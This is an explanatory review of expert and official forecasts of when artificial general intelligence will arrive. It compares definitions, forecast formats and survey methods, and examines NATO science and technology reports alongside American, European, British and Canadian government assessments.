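# Expert and official forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive

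## What counts as AGI and how forecasts of it are stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Official bodies, AI researchers, trained forecasters, modellers and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of when it will arrive. These estimates, called "timelines" in the field, range from 2027 to past 2050. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they use the term "AGI" for different events.

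Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term "artificial general intelligence" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. It appealed to researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess of the Deep Blue computer, and who wanted a name for the original goal of a broadly capable machine. The term has never had a precise definition. Even "matches humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out.

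Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, sort definitions of AGI by how much work the machine must be able to do. The narrowest require only AI research. Broader ones require all the desk-based parts of science, all cognitive work in the economy, or all work, including physical labour. Negele and colleagues think AI might meet these definitions in roughly that order if progress remains fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify. They read OpenAI's well-known definition, a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work", as arguably including physical labour, while the International AI Safety Report's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

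### The events behind the dates

Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users, runs two much-cited questions. The easier asks about what the site now labels "weakly general" AI. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests:

- a Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, at the standard of a competition called the Loebner Silver Prize
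- 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- a 75th-percentile score on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

One system must do all of this. It has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, so a bundle of specialised programs would not qualify.

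The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four tests. A copy of the criteria from February 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, lists a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, with judges actively trying to unmask the machine, an average of 90% on a question set spanning many fields, and a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. The fourth test, which also appears in a mirror of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is 90% on programming problems of job-interview difficulty. Fixed tests make a question easier to settle, but they can miss what people care about. For example, a system could meet the weaker criteria without replacing any workers, or do every desk job but fail the stronger criteria because it can't assemble the model car.

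The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the term AGI. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a series of milestones, starting with the automated coder, an AI that can take over all the coding work of an AI company. A system qualifies if, with 5% of the computing power of a present-day AI company and no human coders, it could keep the work going as fast as human coders would without AI. A higher milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group translates as the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. That is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, so treating the group's automated-coder date as its AGI date makes its AGI forecast look earlier than it is.

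The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, uses a demanding definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says that a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it is first available.

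Surveys of AI researchers use two further targets. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The second is full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

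High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should be at least as hard to achieve as full automation of labor (FAOL), since an occupation is made of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every job. Researchers still put FAOL decades later. The survey's wording does not support explaining this gap by the time it takes to put machines to work, because it asks whether the machines "could be built". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and staff checked, nevertheless describes FAOL as including that time.

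The table runs roughly from the easier targets to the harder ones.

| Target | Work it covers | Standard to meet | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Four tests, none physical | Set scores, within reach of a typical college-educated person | None |
| Automated coder | Coding at one AI company | The company's whole coding staff | 5% of the company's computing power |
| "General" AI | Four tests, one with a robot | Set scores, within reach of at least some people | None |
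| LEAP's AGI | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |

The order is only rough. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which makes it easier to meet than HLMI, but it also requires a product on the market and sets a high human standard, while HLMI refers only to "human workers". The automated coder has to do only one job, but it must do that job extremely well.

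Some academics would set the bar lower than most of these. Johnson, of UC San Diego, describes one such proposal, which does not require perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind that works like a human one. Its evidence comes in tiers, from ordinary conversation up to olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems. Negele and colleagues note that AI models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so someone who accepts a bar like this may think there is little left to forecast.

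Forecasts of AGI would still differ even if everyone agreed on a definition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, forecast very different dates.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest forecast gives a single date, such as "AGI by 2030". This is easy to remember but hard to interpret, because the speaker may mean that 2030 is the most likely year, the earliest plausible year, or a year by which AGI is almost certain to have arrived.

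A median year is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Forecasters prefer it to an average because many of them allow some chance that AGI never arrives, and no one can average a list of years that includes "never". A median of 2040 leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2040 or not at all, so its absence in 2041 would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

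A full forecast is a probability curve, which gives for every year the chance that the event has happened by then. Publishers usually report only a few points on the curve. Metaculus shows the years at which it passes 25%, 50% and 75%. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave his own forecast as a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two points are about five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. AGI curves are often lopsided like this because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen very far in the future.

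A median forecast doesn't show how a forecaster's probability is spread across years. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters in late 2026 use the same definition of AGI and both give a median of 2040, but they could still disagree about how likely much earlier or later dates are.

| Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 4% | 35% |
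| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 95% | 62% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% |

The first forecaster regards AGI as a long engineering job of roughly known length. The second thinks present methods may well be enough, in which case AGI comes soon, but that if they are not, nobody knows what is missing. The first puts the chance of AGI within five years at 1 in 25, and the second at better than 1 in 3. A newspaper would report that the two agree, but the difference matters to a ministry deciding what to prepare for in that period.

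AI Impacts builds its group forecast from individual answers. It asks half its respondents for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. It fits a smooth curve, based on the gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then averages the curves year by year. The group's median is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may differ from the typical respondent's own median. Because a gamma curve eventually rises toward 100%, the method treats any chance that HLMI never arrives as a chance that it arrives very late.

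A scenario describes how events might unfold and need not carry any probability. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040; without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The project calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the year in the title is not the group's forecast. Scenarios are still useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are, and recommend treating AGI forecasts the same way.

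Conditional forecasts need the most careful reading. A conditional forecast holds only if something else is assumed. LEAP's has two steps: panelists give the chance that AGI arrives before 2100, and then the year they expect if it does. To get the plain chance of AGI by a given year, the reader has to multiply:

chance by year *t* = (chance before 2100) × (chance by year *t*, if it comes before 2100)

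A hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 60% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2060. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2060 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches about 83%, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5, and that could easily be twenty years later. Reporting "median 2060" without the condition makes the forecaster sound much more confident than they are.

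Other conditions appear in the detailed wording of the questions. Respondents to the HLMI question must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which rules out a major war. Sarma and colleagues would like more conditions tied to decisions, so that forecasts show, for example, how the date would move under a different level of investment or a different diplomatic course. An official cannot learn from a 20% chance alone whether government action would change it.

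### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases, and the set of comparable cases is the reference class. If a city promises a rail tunnel by 2030, and 6 of the last 30 such tunnels opened on time, a sensible outsider starts from 20% and then considers what is special about this one. The difficulty with AGI is choosing the class. One could count the decades in which researchers have tried and failed to build it, or look at how often engineers have eventually built other things they set out to invent. These classes give different starting numbers, and no calculation can show which class is right. Forecasters call starting from a base rate the "outside view", and Negele and colleagues note that models built on it usually give later dates than models of the technology itself.

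### Checking a forecast before its date

Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 today, but forecasters can also make predictions that can be checked sooner. LEAP asks its panel to forecast the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this figure was already in the range of the median forecasts for the whole of 2026, which gave useful evidence within weeks about the panel's near-term judgement.

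Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote at the end of 2025 that he would take a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and a doubling or less as evidence for later ones.

The weak point is the link between the near milestone and AGI. Kokotajlo relies on METR's trend because he has nothing better, and he says he is unsure whether an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one month or a hundred years. A forecaster could therefore predict the next three readings correctly and still be wrong about AGI by decades. Kokotajlo also expects the measure to become impractical, since longer tasks cost METR far more to build and to time with human workers.

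Forecast dates come from people with very different methods and interests. NATO's science and technology staff, governments and other official bodies write assessments for planners. AI Impacts surveys thousands of researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute questions its panel and superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, while Metaculus takes forecasts from its users. METR and the research institute Epoch AI measure trends, and groups such as the AI Futures Project build models on them. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have a commercial interest in what the public believes about it. Their critics, many of them academics, dispute their reasoning. Other researchers have checked how old predictions of human-level AI turned out, or calculated base rates from the history of technology.

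## NATO's science and technology reports on AGI

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) is the alliance's research body and works through a network of several thousand scientists, engineers and analysts. Every two or three years it publishes a report on the technologies it expects to matter to NATO over the next twenty years. The 2020, 2023 and 2025 editions all mention AGI briefly, and the closest they come to a forecast is one sentence in the 2020 edition.

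According to a disclaimer in all three editions, the reports offer "considered advice" to the leaders of NATO and its member states and do not represent the official position of the alliance or of any government. Their judgements about AGI are therefore those of the STO's staff, not an official NATO forecast.

### The 2020 judgement and where it came from

In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) identified eight fields they expected to disrupt military affairs by 2040, including AI, hypersonic flight and quantum technology. They expected AI to have a significant effect on military capabilities within five to ten years, through uses such as intelligence analysis, logistics and cyber defence, and they repeated a comparison of its strategic impact to that of nuclear weapons.

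Reding and Eaton express their doubts about AGI in part of one paragraph in the appendix on AI. They saw early signs that AI research was reaching a plateau, and they noted that several writers feared another "AI winter", a period of slow growth and disappointment. They cite two press articles, one from 2017 arguing that progress was less impressive than it looked and one from 2019 reporting that Facebook's head of AI thought development was slowing. They define AGI as "human-level generalised intelligent behaviour" and write that, after more than 60 years of research, it remains "a very difficult or perhaps even chimeric goal". They think AI systems are unlikely to reach that level within 20 years, that is, by 2040.

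Reding and Eaton make two separate claims in the paragraph. "Chimeric" suggests that AGI may be impossible, or at least that researchers are pursuing something that doesn't exist. "Unlikely within 20 years" is only about timing, and someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually could agree with it. Their only argument for the first claim is the long history of failure. For the second, they give one reference, number 228 in their bibliography.

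That reference is a news story by James Vincent in The Verge (2018). It reports what the writer Martin Ford calls a "very informal survey", which he ran while interviewing 23 well-known AI researchers and entrepreneurs for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). Ford asked each of them for a year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Five declined to answer, and most of the others would answer only anonymously. The 18 answers averaged 2099. The two people who let Ford publish their names gave the earliest and latest years. Ray Kurzweil of Google said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

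The average of 2099 is a weak basis for a statement about the next 20 years, even though it is far beyond 2040 and would still be about 2093 without Brooks's answer. Ford asked only for the year by which each person thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, so the answers don't show how likely they thought it was by 2040. The answers also varied widely. The list in the excerpt published by Packt (2018) begins with 2029, 2036 and 2038, so at least three of the 18 thought AGI had an even chance or better of arriving before the end of the period the NATO report covers.

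The poll was also unusually pessimistic for its time. Ford told The Verge that earlier surveys of researchers tended to give dates about 30 years away. He suspected that age partly explained the difference, since several of his interviewees were in their 70s and had lived through the field's earlier disappointments. Larger surveys from the same period better address Reding and Eaton's question. According to a table compiled by AI Impacts, the 296 respondents to a 2019 survey by GovAI, an AI governance research group, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2059. GovAI recruited them through two machine-learning conferences. The 164 respondents to another survey in the table, by Gruetzemacher, gave a 10% chance by 2046.

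So the 2020 judgement was close to mainstream opinion among researchers, even though the report cited a poor source for it. Using the GovAI survey, the report could have put the chance of AGI by 2040 at roughly one in ten, which would justify calling it "unlikely" but not "chimeric".

In The Verge's article, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Ford's interviewees, also warned against relying on such estimates. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared in September 1933 that nobody would ever extract energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read the speech the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell argued that AGI needed similar breakthroughs, which bigger datasets and faster machines would not supply, and that estimating when they would arrive was futile. His example is as much a reason to doubt a confident "not within 20 years" as a confident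 early date. Reding and Eaton cite the article for its dates but omit Russell's argument.

### What the technology tables measure

The NATO reports contain dates for AI, which a reader could easily mistake for dates for AGI. The dates come from tables that rate each technology on a few scales. The most important scale is the technology readiness level (TRL), which NASA developed to describe how mature a technology is. At TRL 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At TRL 4, they have shown that components work in a laboratory, and at TRL 6, they have demonstrated a prototype in a realistic setting. At TRL 9, the finished system has worked successfully in actual operations.

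The 2020 edition rates three areas of AI. The "horizon" is, roughly, the year by which the technology should be mature.

| Area of AI | Expected impact | Attention | TRL in 2020 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced algorithms | Revolutionary | Expectations | 4 | 2030 |
| Applied AI | Revolutionary | Expectations | 6 | 2030 |
| Human-machine symbiosis | High | Trigger | 4 | 2035 |

The "attention" column refers to the hype cycle, a pattern popularised by the consulting firm Gartner. An event triggers interest in a technology, expectations rise too high, disappointment follows, and people may eventually find productive uses for it. In 2020 Reding and Eaton thought expectations for AI algorithms and applications were high, while the study of how people and machines work together had only just begun to attract interest.

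This table has no row for AGI. "Advanced algorithms" covers research on machine learning, deep learning, defences against deliberate attacks on AI systems, and computer hardware modelled on the brain. All of this research could be mature by 2030 without any system reaching human-level generality.

Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023), in *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*, kept this approach and explained it much more fully, with a second volume for methods and detailed analysis. They collected more than four thousand books, articles and reports, and used a new computer model, the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model, to search for trends in millions of English-language papers and abstracts. For the TRLs, they relied mainly on the STO's continuing technology watch, other organisations' studies of the future, published TRL calculators and a survey of the STO's own network.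 The survey has its own appendix.

The reports describe the model's results as "more indicative than definitive" and the ratings of broad technology areas as "somewhat fuzzy". The model covers only papers in English and no patents, which limits what it can show about work in China. The survey is weaker as evidence about AI because members of the STO network work across ten fields, from biotechnology to propulsion, and many of them know no more about AGI than any other well-informed scientist. They are well placed to judge whether a sensor is ready for use on a ship, but surveys of machine-learning researchers are a better source on AGI.

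In the 2023 table for AI, the category "Advanced AI" is at TRL 3–4 with a horizon of 2035 or later. Like "advanced algorithms" in 2020, this category is a heading for a broad area of research, so the entry isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. AGI appears in the AI appendix mainly as a keyword and in a "conjecture card". Reding and colleagues use keywords to map areas of research and their connections. Conjecture cards are short vignettes about how someone might use a technology one day, and Reding and colleagues say that they do not necessarily reflect research that NATO or its members are doing. Neither the keyword nor the card is a judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive.

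A technology readiness level (TRL) might not have meant much for AGI anyway, because the scale works best when engineers know what they are building and which steps remain. Ford's interviewees disagreed about what remained to be done. Some thought that the basic tools for AGI already existed and needed only time and effort, which might put AGI at TRL 3 or 4. Others thought that several fundamental discoveries were still missing, in which case AGI might not be on the scale at all, because nobody has observed the basic principles.

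The 2023 edition used the same method as the 2020 edition but differed in tone. The 2020 edition expressed concern about a plateau, whereas in 2023 Reding and colleagues listed AI among the fields making "insatiable" progress. At the report's launch in Brussels, Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană spoke of technologies developing at a dizzying pace, according to NATO (2023). The 2023 edition formally replaces the 2020 one, so the earlier forecast of "unlikely within 20 years" should be quoted with its date.

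### One conditional sentence in 2025

NATO released the next edition, its Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, on 9 April 2025. The report describes six broad trends that connect technology to politics and economics, whereas the previous edition listed technologies. One trend is a "race for AI and quantum superiority", mainly between the United States and China.

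The chapter on that race mentions AGI once. The authors predict that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, will transform how scientists do research, and then write, "If Artificial General Intelligence is developed, its effects will be even more revolutionary." They give no date or probability for AGI and don't say what its effects would be.

The wording has still changed noticeably since 2020, when the STO called AGI "chimeric". The STO now says AGI would matter a great deal if it happened, but says very little about whether or when it will. Its sentence is consistent with AGI arriving in two years or never.

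The STO gave dates for other uncertain technologies. The same chapter cites experts who expect reliable quantum computing by 2029 and others who expect quantum technologies to be worth trillions of dollars by 2035. Forecasts of AGI were just as easy to find in 2025. The STO may have thought the AGI forecasts varied too much to be useful, or that the subject was too speculative for a report aimed at senior leaders, but it doesn't explain why it left them out.

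A chart near the front of the report shows when respondents expected each of the six trends to reach full maturity, between 2025 and 2045, and how strongly they expected it to affect NATO. The chart doesn't provide a forecast for AGI either. Respondents rated the AI and quantum race as one trend, so their answers combine two technologies at very different stages, and the race could reach "maturity" without producing a machine with human-level abilities.

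*A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticises the report for technological determinism, meaning that it treats innovation as an outside force acting on politics when the two shape each other. This seems too strong for the whole report, because the STO says explicitly that geopolitical competition and technological development will drive each other. The criticism better fits the sentence on AGI, which presents it as something that may or may not arrive, although the same chapter discusses investment, education and access to energy. The allies can influence all of these, and some could change when AGI arrives.

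### How far the reports work as forecasts

Reding and Eaton write that their report does not try to predict the future in detail, which they call "a difficult task at best, and impossible at worst", and the 2023 edition repeats this. It would be unfair to hold either edition to the standards of a forecasting tournament, but "unlikely within the next 20 years" is still a forecast, and readers can use it only if they know what it means.

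The word "unlikely" is too vague to score precisely. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecaster who had given it a 5% chance by 2040 would score 0.90, while one who had given it 40% would score 0.36. Both could honestly have written "unlikely" in 2020, so readers could tell that the forecast favored the wrong outcome, but not how large its error was.

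"Human-level generalised intelligent behaviour" is no easier to define. Reding and Eaton set no test and don't say which humans they mean or how many kinds of task a system must handle. They refer to a "level of cognitive ability", which suggests they would not require a robot. The forecast could still succeed or fail depending on which of the earlier definitions a reader applies.

The rolling window makes the forecast even harder to check. Each edition covers the next 20 years, so the end point has moved from 2040 to 2043 and then to 2045. This is sensible for planning, but the STO doesn't say in the later editions whether it still stands by its 2020 statement, so a reader can't tell whether it changed its mind about AGI or just stopped discussing the date.

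### The case for caution, and its limits

Defence planners have good reasons to be slow to act on forecasts of AGI. Armed forces keep major equipment for decades and can't easily reverse a large purchase, and nobody can yet specify, cost or test a weapon or headquarters that depends on AGI. Reding and Eaton chose their eight fields by looking for technologies that were likely to be available and affordable within 20 years and that would challenge NATO forces or change planning decisions. These criteria excluded any technology they thought unlikely to exist by 2040.

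Much of the useful preparation for military AI doesn't depend on AGI. The 2020 appendix devotes far more space to whether the allies' AI systems will work together, how to check that they are reliable enough for operations, and what happens when an opponent with fewer legal limits lets machines make more of the decisions than it does to AGI. These problems exist with today's systems and would probably get worse with more capable ones.

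*Science and technology trends* (2025), published by Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, describes the hype cycle as the usual course for new technologies. An alliance that moved its money at every peak of excitement would waste a lot of it. But the hype cycle is a poor guide to any particular technology, since success may follow disappointment. The report notes that "data" has left NATO's list of emerging technologies because officials now regard it as mature. Reding and Eaton worried about a plateau in 2020, but it has not held AI back so far, since models had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025.

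Regular revision also makes caution less risky, because if the STO is too pessimistic in one edition, it can correct itself in the next. This works if warning signs appear several years before AGI does, but it works badly if AI moves from impressive to general within the two or three years between reports. The 2025 report gives some reason to worry about this. It calls AI and quantum technology less predictable in their long-term effects than other wide-ranging fields, and it notes that private companies, not governments, now drive most innovation. It would help if the STO also published a short list of developments that would make it revise its view before the next edition was due, and writing one would take very little effort.

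The STO could also be cautious about the date of AGI and still say more about its consequences. In 2025 the STO itself recommended, much as the RAND review does, that leaders consider several possible futures because they can't know which shocks to prepare for. AGI is an obvious candidate for such an exercise. The GovAI survey's 10% chance of AGI by 2039 would easily justify paying a few people to work out what NATO should do if it came, though it would not justify buying equipment for a world with AGI.

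## What other governments and official bodies have said

Other public bodies have written more about AGI than NATO's STO has, and some give dates. The documents differ widely in authority because government staff wrote some, outside experts wrote others for a government, and independent researchers wrote others hoping to persuade one. Few state a government's own view of when AGI will arrive.

### The American forecast of 2016

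The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The council's subcommittee on AI prepared the report after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. The subcommittee had members from about twenty departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA. The council's Committee on Technology then reviewed the report and agreed with it.

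In the report's cover letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, call it "very unlikely" that machines will show "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" in the next 20 years, which means by 2036. The main text is vaguer. There the committee agrees with what it describes as a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". A footnote to that sentence gives a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only 14 years away, the consensus was looser than the main text suggests.

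The council set a high bar for general AI, requiring behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Its main technical argument was that each application of AI seemed to need its own methods, so researchers had made little progress extending narrow systems into general ones. This argument was reasonable in 2016 but weakened long before 2036. Glenn (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, describes Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 different tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm, using the same learned settings. Gato was far from AGI, and the council's forecast could still turn out to be right, but one of the main reasons for it no longer holds.

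The council also concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government's near-term policy should be almost exactly the same whether or not the worries were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on longer-term ones. If that is right, the date of AGI hardly matters to a policymaker. Like NATO's caution, though, this approach works only if warning signs come early enough. The council wanted the government to monitor AI worldwide for such signs, and it told its subcommittee to watch for technical milestones.

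### European and British work in 2023

Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, wrote a paper in February 2023 for a foresight exercise on Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. He was an outside author, so the paper doesn't give the EU's position. He reports that some experts think AGI is possible "within ten to twenty years", some think it could come before 2030, and others think it will never come.

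Glenn took all of these dates from other sources, mainly a web page that summarizes expert surveys and Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI. The Metaculus question is a poor match for his definition of AGI, which includes a system that continually rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. A machine could pass all four of the Metaculus tests without doing this.

Glenn's best argument doesn't depend on exactly when AGI will arrive. He estimates that governments might take ten, twenty or more years to negotiate an AGI treaty and set up a body to enforce it. If so, they would have to start immediately even if AGI were twenty years away. The same reasoning applies to any preparation that takes about as many years as the most optimistic forecasters expect before AGI arrives.

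The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* in 2023. It accompanied *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the AI Safety Summit that November. Civil servants produced both papers, but each carries a notice that it does not represent government policy.

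GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Their estimates for a first AGI ran "from 2025 to 2070 to never", and several people at leading AI laboratories thought some form of it possible within five to ten years. GO-Science also looked at surveys from 2011 to 2022, which put the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2068. It warned that many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not inspect the companies' models.

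GO-Science did not choose among these dates. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress and may draw on too narrow a group of experts. It said a numerical forecast for AI could miss, for example, the effects of new laws, public resistance, or combining several AI systems. It also said that concentrating on AGI "may not be productive", since particular abilities could make a system dangerous or useful even if it still lagged behind people in others.

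### How the British scenarios work

GO-Science wrote five scenarios for 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes them at length, and its 2026 replacement, *AI Scenarios 2030*, explains how the team arrived at them.

The team first picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. For each factor, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 32 possible worlds. Using a technique called morphological analysis, the team compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13 worlds. Experts voted for the five that they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story for each.

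AGI appears in one of the five scenarios, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". As 2030 approaches, a large company launches a service "badged as AGI", and the evidence seems to support the claim despite some scepticism. The system can apparently do almost any cognitive task without specific training, and cautious tests suggest that it might be able to improve itself. GO-Science never confirms that the system is AGI, which is consistent with its view that people will disagree about whether any future system meets the threshold. Another scenario, with unpredictable open-source agents, also gets the top capability score of 5 but includes no claim of AGI. At the other end of the scale, "AI Disappoints" scores 1.

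The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so AGI's appearance in one of the five does not mean that GO-Science gave it a 20% chance. The team left out any response from the British government so that officials could use the scenarios to test policies. It also excluded largely favourable futures, because most of its experts thought that good outcomes would need government action. GO-Science calls it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030, so a probability for any of these scenarios exactly as written would have been almost meaningless. It could still have estimated the probability of the level of AI capability in each.

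The 2026 edition says likelihoods are "outside the scope" and gives a more general defence of leaving them out. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That is true, but a probability can still be useful because it describes how uncertain the forecaster is, as when she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035.

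### Shorter dates in 2025

Some European officials were much bolder by 2025. Negele and colleagues quote European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who told that year's EU budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026. "Approach human reasoning" is not the same as AGI, and it is so vague that almost any substantial progress in AI could be said to fulfil the forecast. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan more cautiously anticipated that the next generation of leading models could bring a leap "towards" AGI, without saying how close they would come.

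In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day scenario exercise in spring 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of "potential short timelines". The authors describe their findings as preliminary, and the recommendations are their own, not the government's.

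In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations in December 2025, Negele and colleagues find it "plausible that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier", with substantial uncertainty. By AGI they mean systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The report is peer-reviewed advice to the European Commission, not a statement by it. Its main recommendation is that the Commission's president order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from someone with technical credibility and high political standing, ideally within six months.

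Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 English-language sources and estimated when AGI would arrive in two ways. They first looked at other people's forecasts, relying especially on Todd's 2025 synthesis of five forecasting communities and Wynroe's 2023 review for Epoch AI. Todd concluded that AGI within 3 to 15 years was a real possibility. Wynroe's weighted summaries were more cautious, with a median of about 2080–2090 for forecasts from explicit models and the mid-2040s for those from personal judgement.

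Neither of Wynroe's medians falls between 2030 and 2040. This doesn't contradict the report, because a date can be plausible without being the most likely one, and Wynroe's review predates much of the recent progress. But a headline such as "RAND expects AGI in the 2030s" would overstate the report. The two reviews also share several sources, including Metaculus, the AI Impacts surveys and the forecasting group Samotsvety, so their broad agreement on forecasts based on personal judgement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate sources.

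The second approach was to ask whether anything would stop progress before AGI. Negele and colleagues examined data, computing power and algorithms. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year. Every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together these give growth of roughly 14 times a year, close to the 15 times quoted in the report for "effective compute".

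They then considered what could slow this growth:

- **Data.** Developers had already used most of the high-quality text on the internet. Models can now also learn from their own attempts at problems, provided that something can check the answers.
- **Electricity.** AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than the total generating capacity of Poland.
- **Money.** Investors may want to see returns on one generation of data centres before they pay for the next.

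Negele and colleagues thought that growth in computing power might slow somewhat, but found no clear obstacle that made near-term AGI implausible. This is useful evidence against a confident prediction that progress will stop, but it doesn't show that more of the same inputs will produce AGI. As they acknowledge, one difficulty is that skills a model learns on easily checked problems may not carry over to other work. For example, an assistant trained to help Americans with their taxes may struggle with a European tax system.

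### The British update of 2026

GO-Science published its new scenarios on 15 June 2026. It produced them with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Like its earlier scenarios, they are not a statement of policy. GO-Science based its description of current systems partly on the International AI Safety Report 2026. Experts nominated by 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD contributed to an earlier edition of that report.

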